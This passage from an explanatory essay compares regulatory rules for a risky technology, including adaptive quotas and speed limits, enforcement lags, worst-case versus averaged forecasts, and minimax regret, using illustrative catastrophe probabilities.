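The quota in the basic model stays fixed because the regulator never learns. An extension in the 2024 version shows that if the regulator does learn, a quota that loosens or tightens with its beliefs gives the best guarantee. In a November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo build the whole model around such adaptive limits and drop the fixed tax because the regulator no longer values revenue. They assume the company is less averse to risk than the regulator and knows everything the regulator knows, possibly more. These limits guarantee the regulator at least what it would get by controlling development itself with only its own information. Drug trials work similarly, since a new drug goes to more people only if the results of the previous phase are good enough.

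*Technology Speed Limits*, by the same two economists, adds time to the model, so companies and regulators can learn by scaling up a technology or by waiting. The regulator works out the development path it would choose with its own information, then caps companies at the level on that path at each date. This adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee however companies learn and however much less cautious they are than the regulator.

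A second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also *time-consistent*. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well in every remaining case and better in some. A regulator whose aims haven't changed therefore has no clear reason to abandon the limit later, though a new government with different aims might.

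These theorems support a hard limit as the form of a rule, but they don't determine how high it should be. A regulator who starts with a badly mistaken belief about the danger will set the limit in the wrong place. The theorems also assume that regulators can enforce the limit without delay and that no rival country ignores it. On the illustrative hazard path, a quota at capability 0.5 that removed all later hazard would leave a 7.4 percent chance of catastrophe if it took effect at once, but 28.9 percent if it took effect after a 12-month lag.

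Koh and Sanguanmoo defend worst-case reasoning for risky technologies because the worst case is realistic and the losses can be enormous, though they do not think it is usually a good guide to policy. They also show that if a regulator's beliefs about companies' learning and preferences are spread widely enough, the rule with the best average result includes a hard limit once the technology can advance far enough.

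That result depends on losses having no upper limit, which lets a few terrible cases outweigh all the others. A probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 100 percent, so an unlikely form of response has only a limited effect on the average. Forecasters who care only about that probability therefore have less reason to rely on the worst case instead of the average.

### Weights or a list of cases

An average gives a single probability, which a government can compare with other risks or use to judge how much a precaution is worth, whereas regret only ranks policies. But a forecaster has little evidence for the weights in the average, and a precise figure like 30.3 percent can make the weights look better founded than they are.

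Robust methods avoid explicit weights, but someone still has to decide which cases to include. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent confident in the saturating form and gives the other 5 percent to a step with a trigger of 0.667. Under the step, a 12-month lag makes the response useless, so the risk is 50 percent with greater efficacy and 33.7 percent with the shorter lag. Greater efficacy has the lower average risk, at 16.1 percent against 18.2 percent, but minimax regret favours the shorter lag because greater efficacy is 16.3 points worse under the unlikely step. Leaving a case out can matter just as much. Gan's guarantee, for instance, holds only if safety research is productive enough.

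A common alternative is to choose the policy that meets a target in the most cases. If the target is a risk of at most 30 percent, the shorter lag meets it under all three forms in the original table. Greater efficacy meets it under only one, although it misses by just 0.1 percentage points under the step form. If the target is 35 percent, both policies meet it under all three forms. If it is 15 percent, only greater efficacy meets it, and only under the saturating form.

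Mogensen and Thorstad ask why a policy should only have to be good enough, and suggest an answer from voting theory. In approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Similarly, each possible future counts as a vote for every policy that meets the target in it. Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that a measure of robustness may really be a probability, though they think this objection may be answerable. Counting a policy's successes across three response forms does treat each form as if it had a weight of one third.

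Forecasters who report a single headline probability will find it hard to avoid averaging over response forms, and they should publish the weights and the result for each form. When a government is choosing between policies, the break-even weight is often more useful than a precise average. In the original example, the government only needs to judge whether the saturating form is more than about 60 percent likely, which is easier than defending an exact weight for every form.
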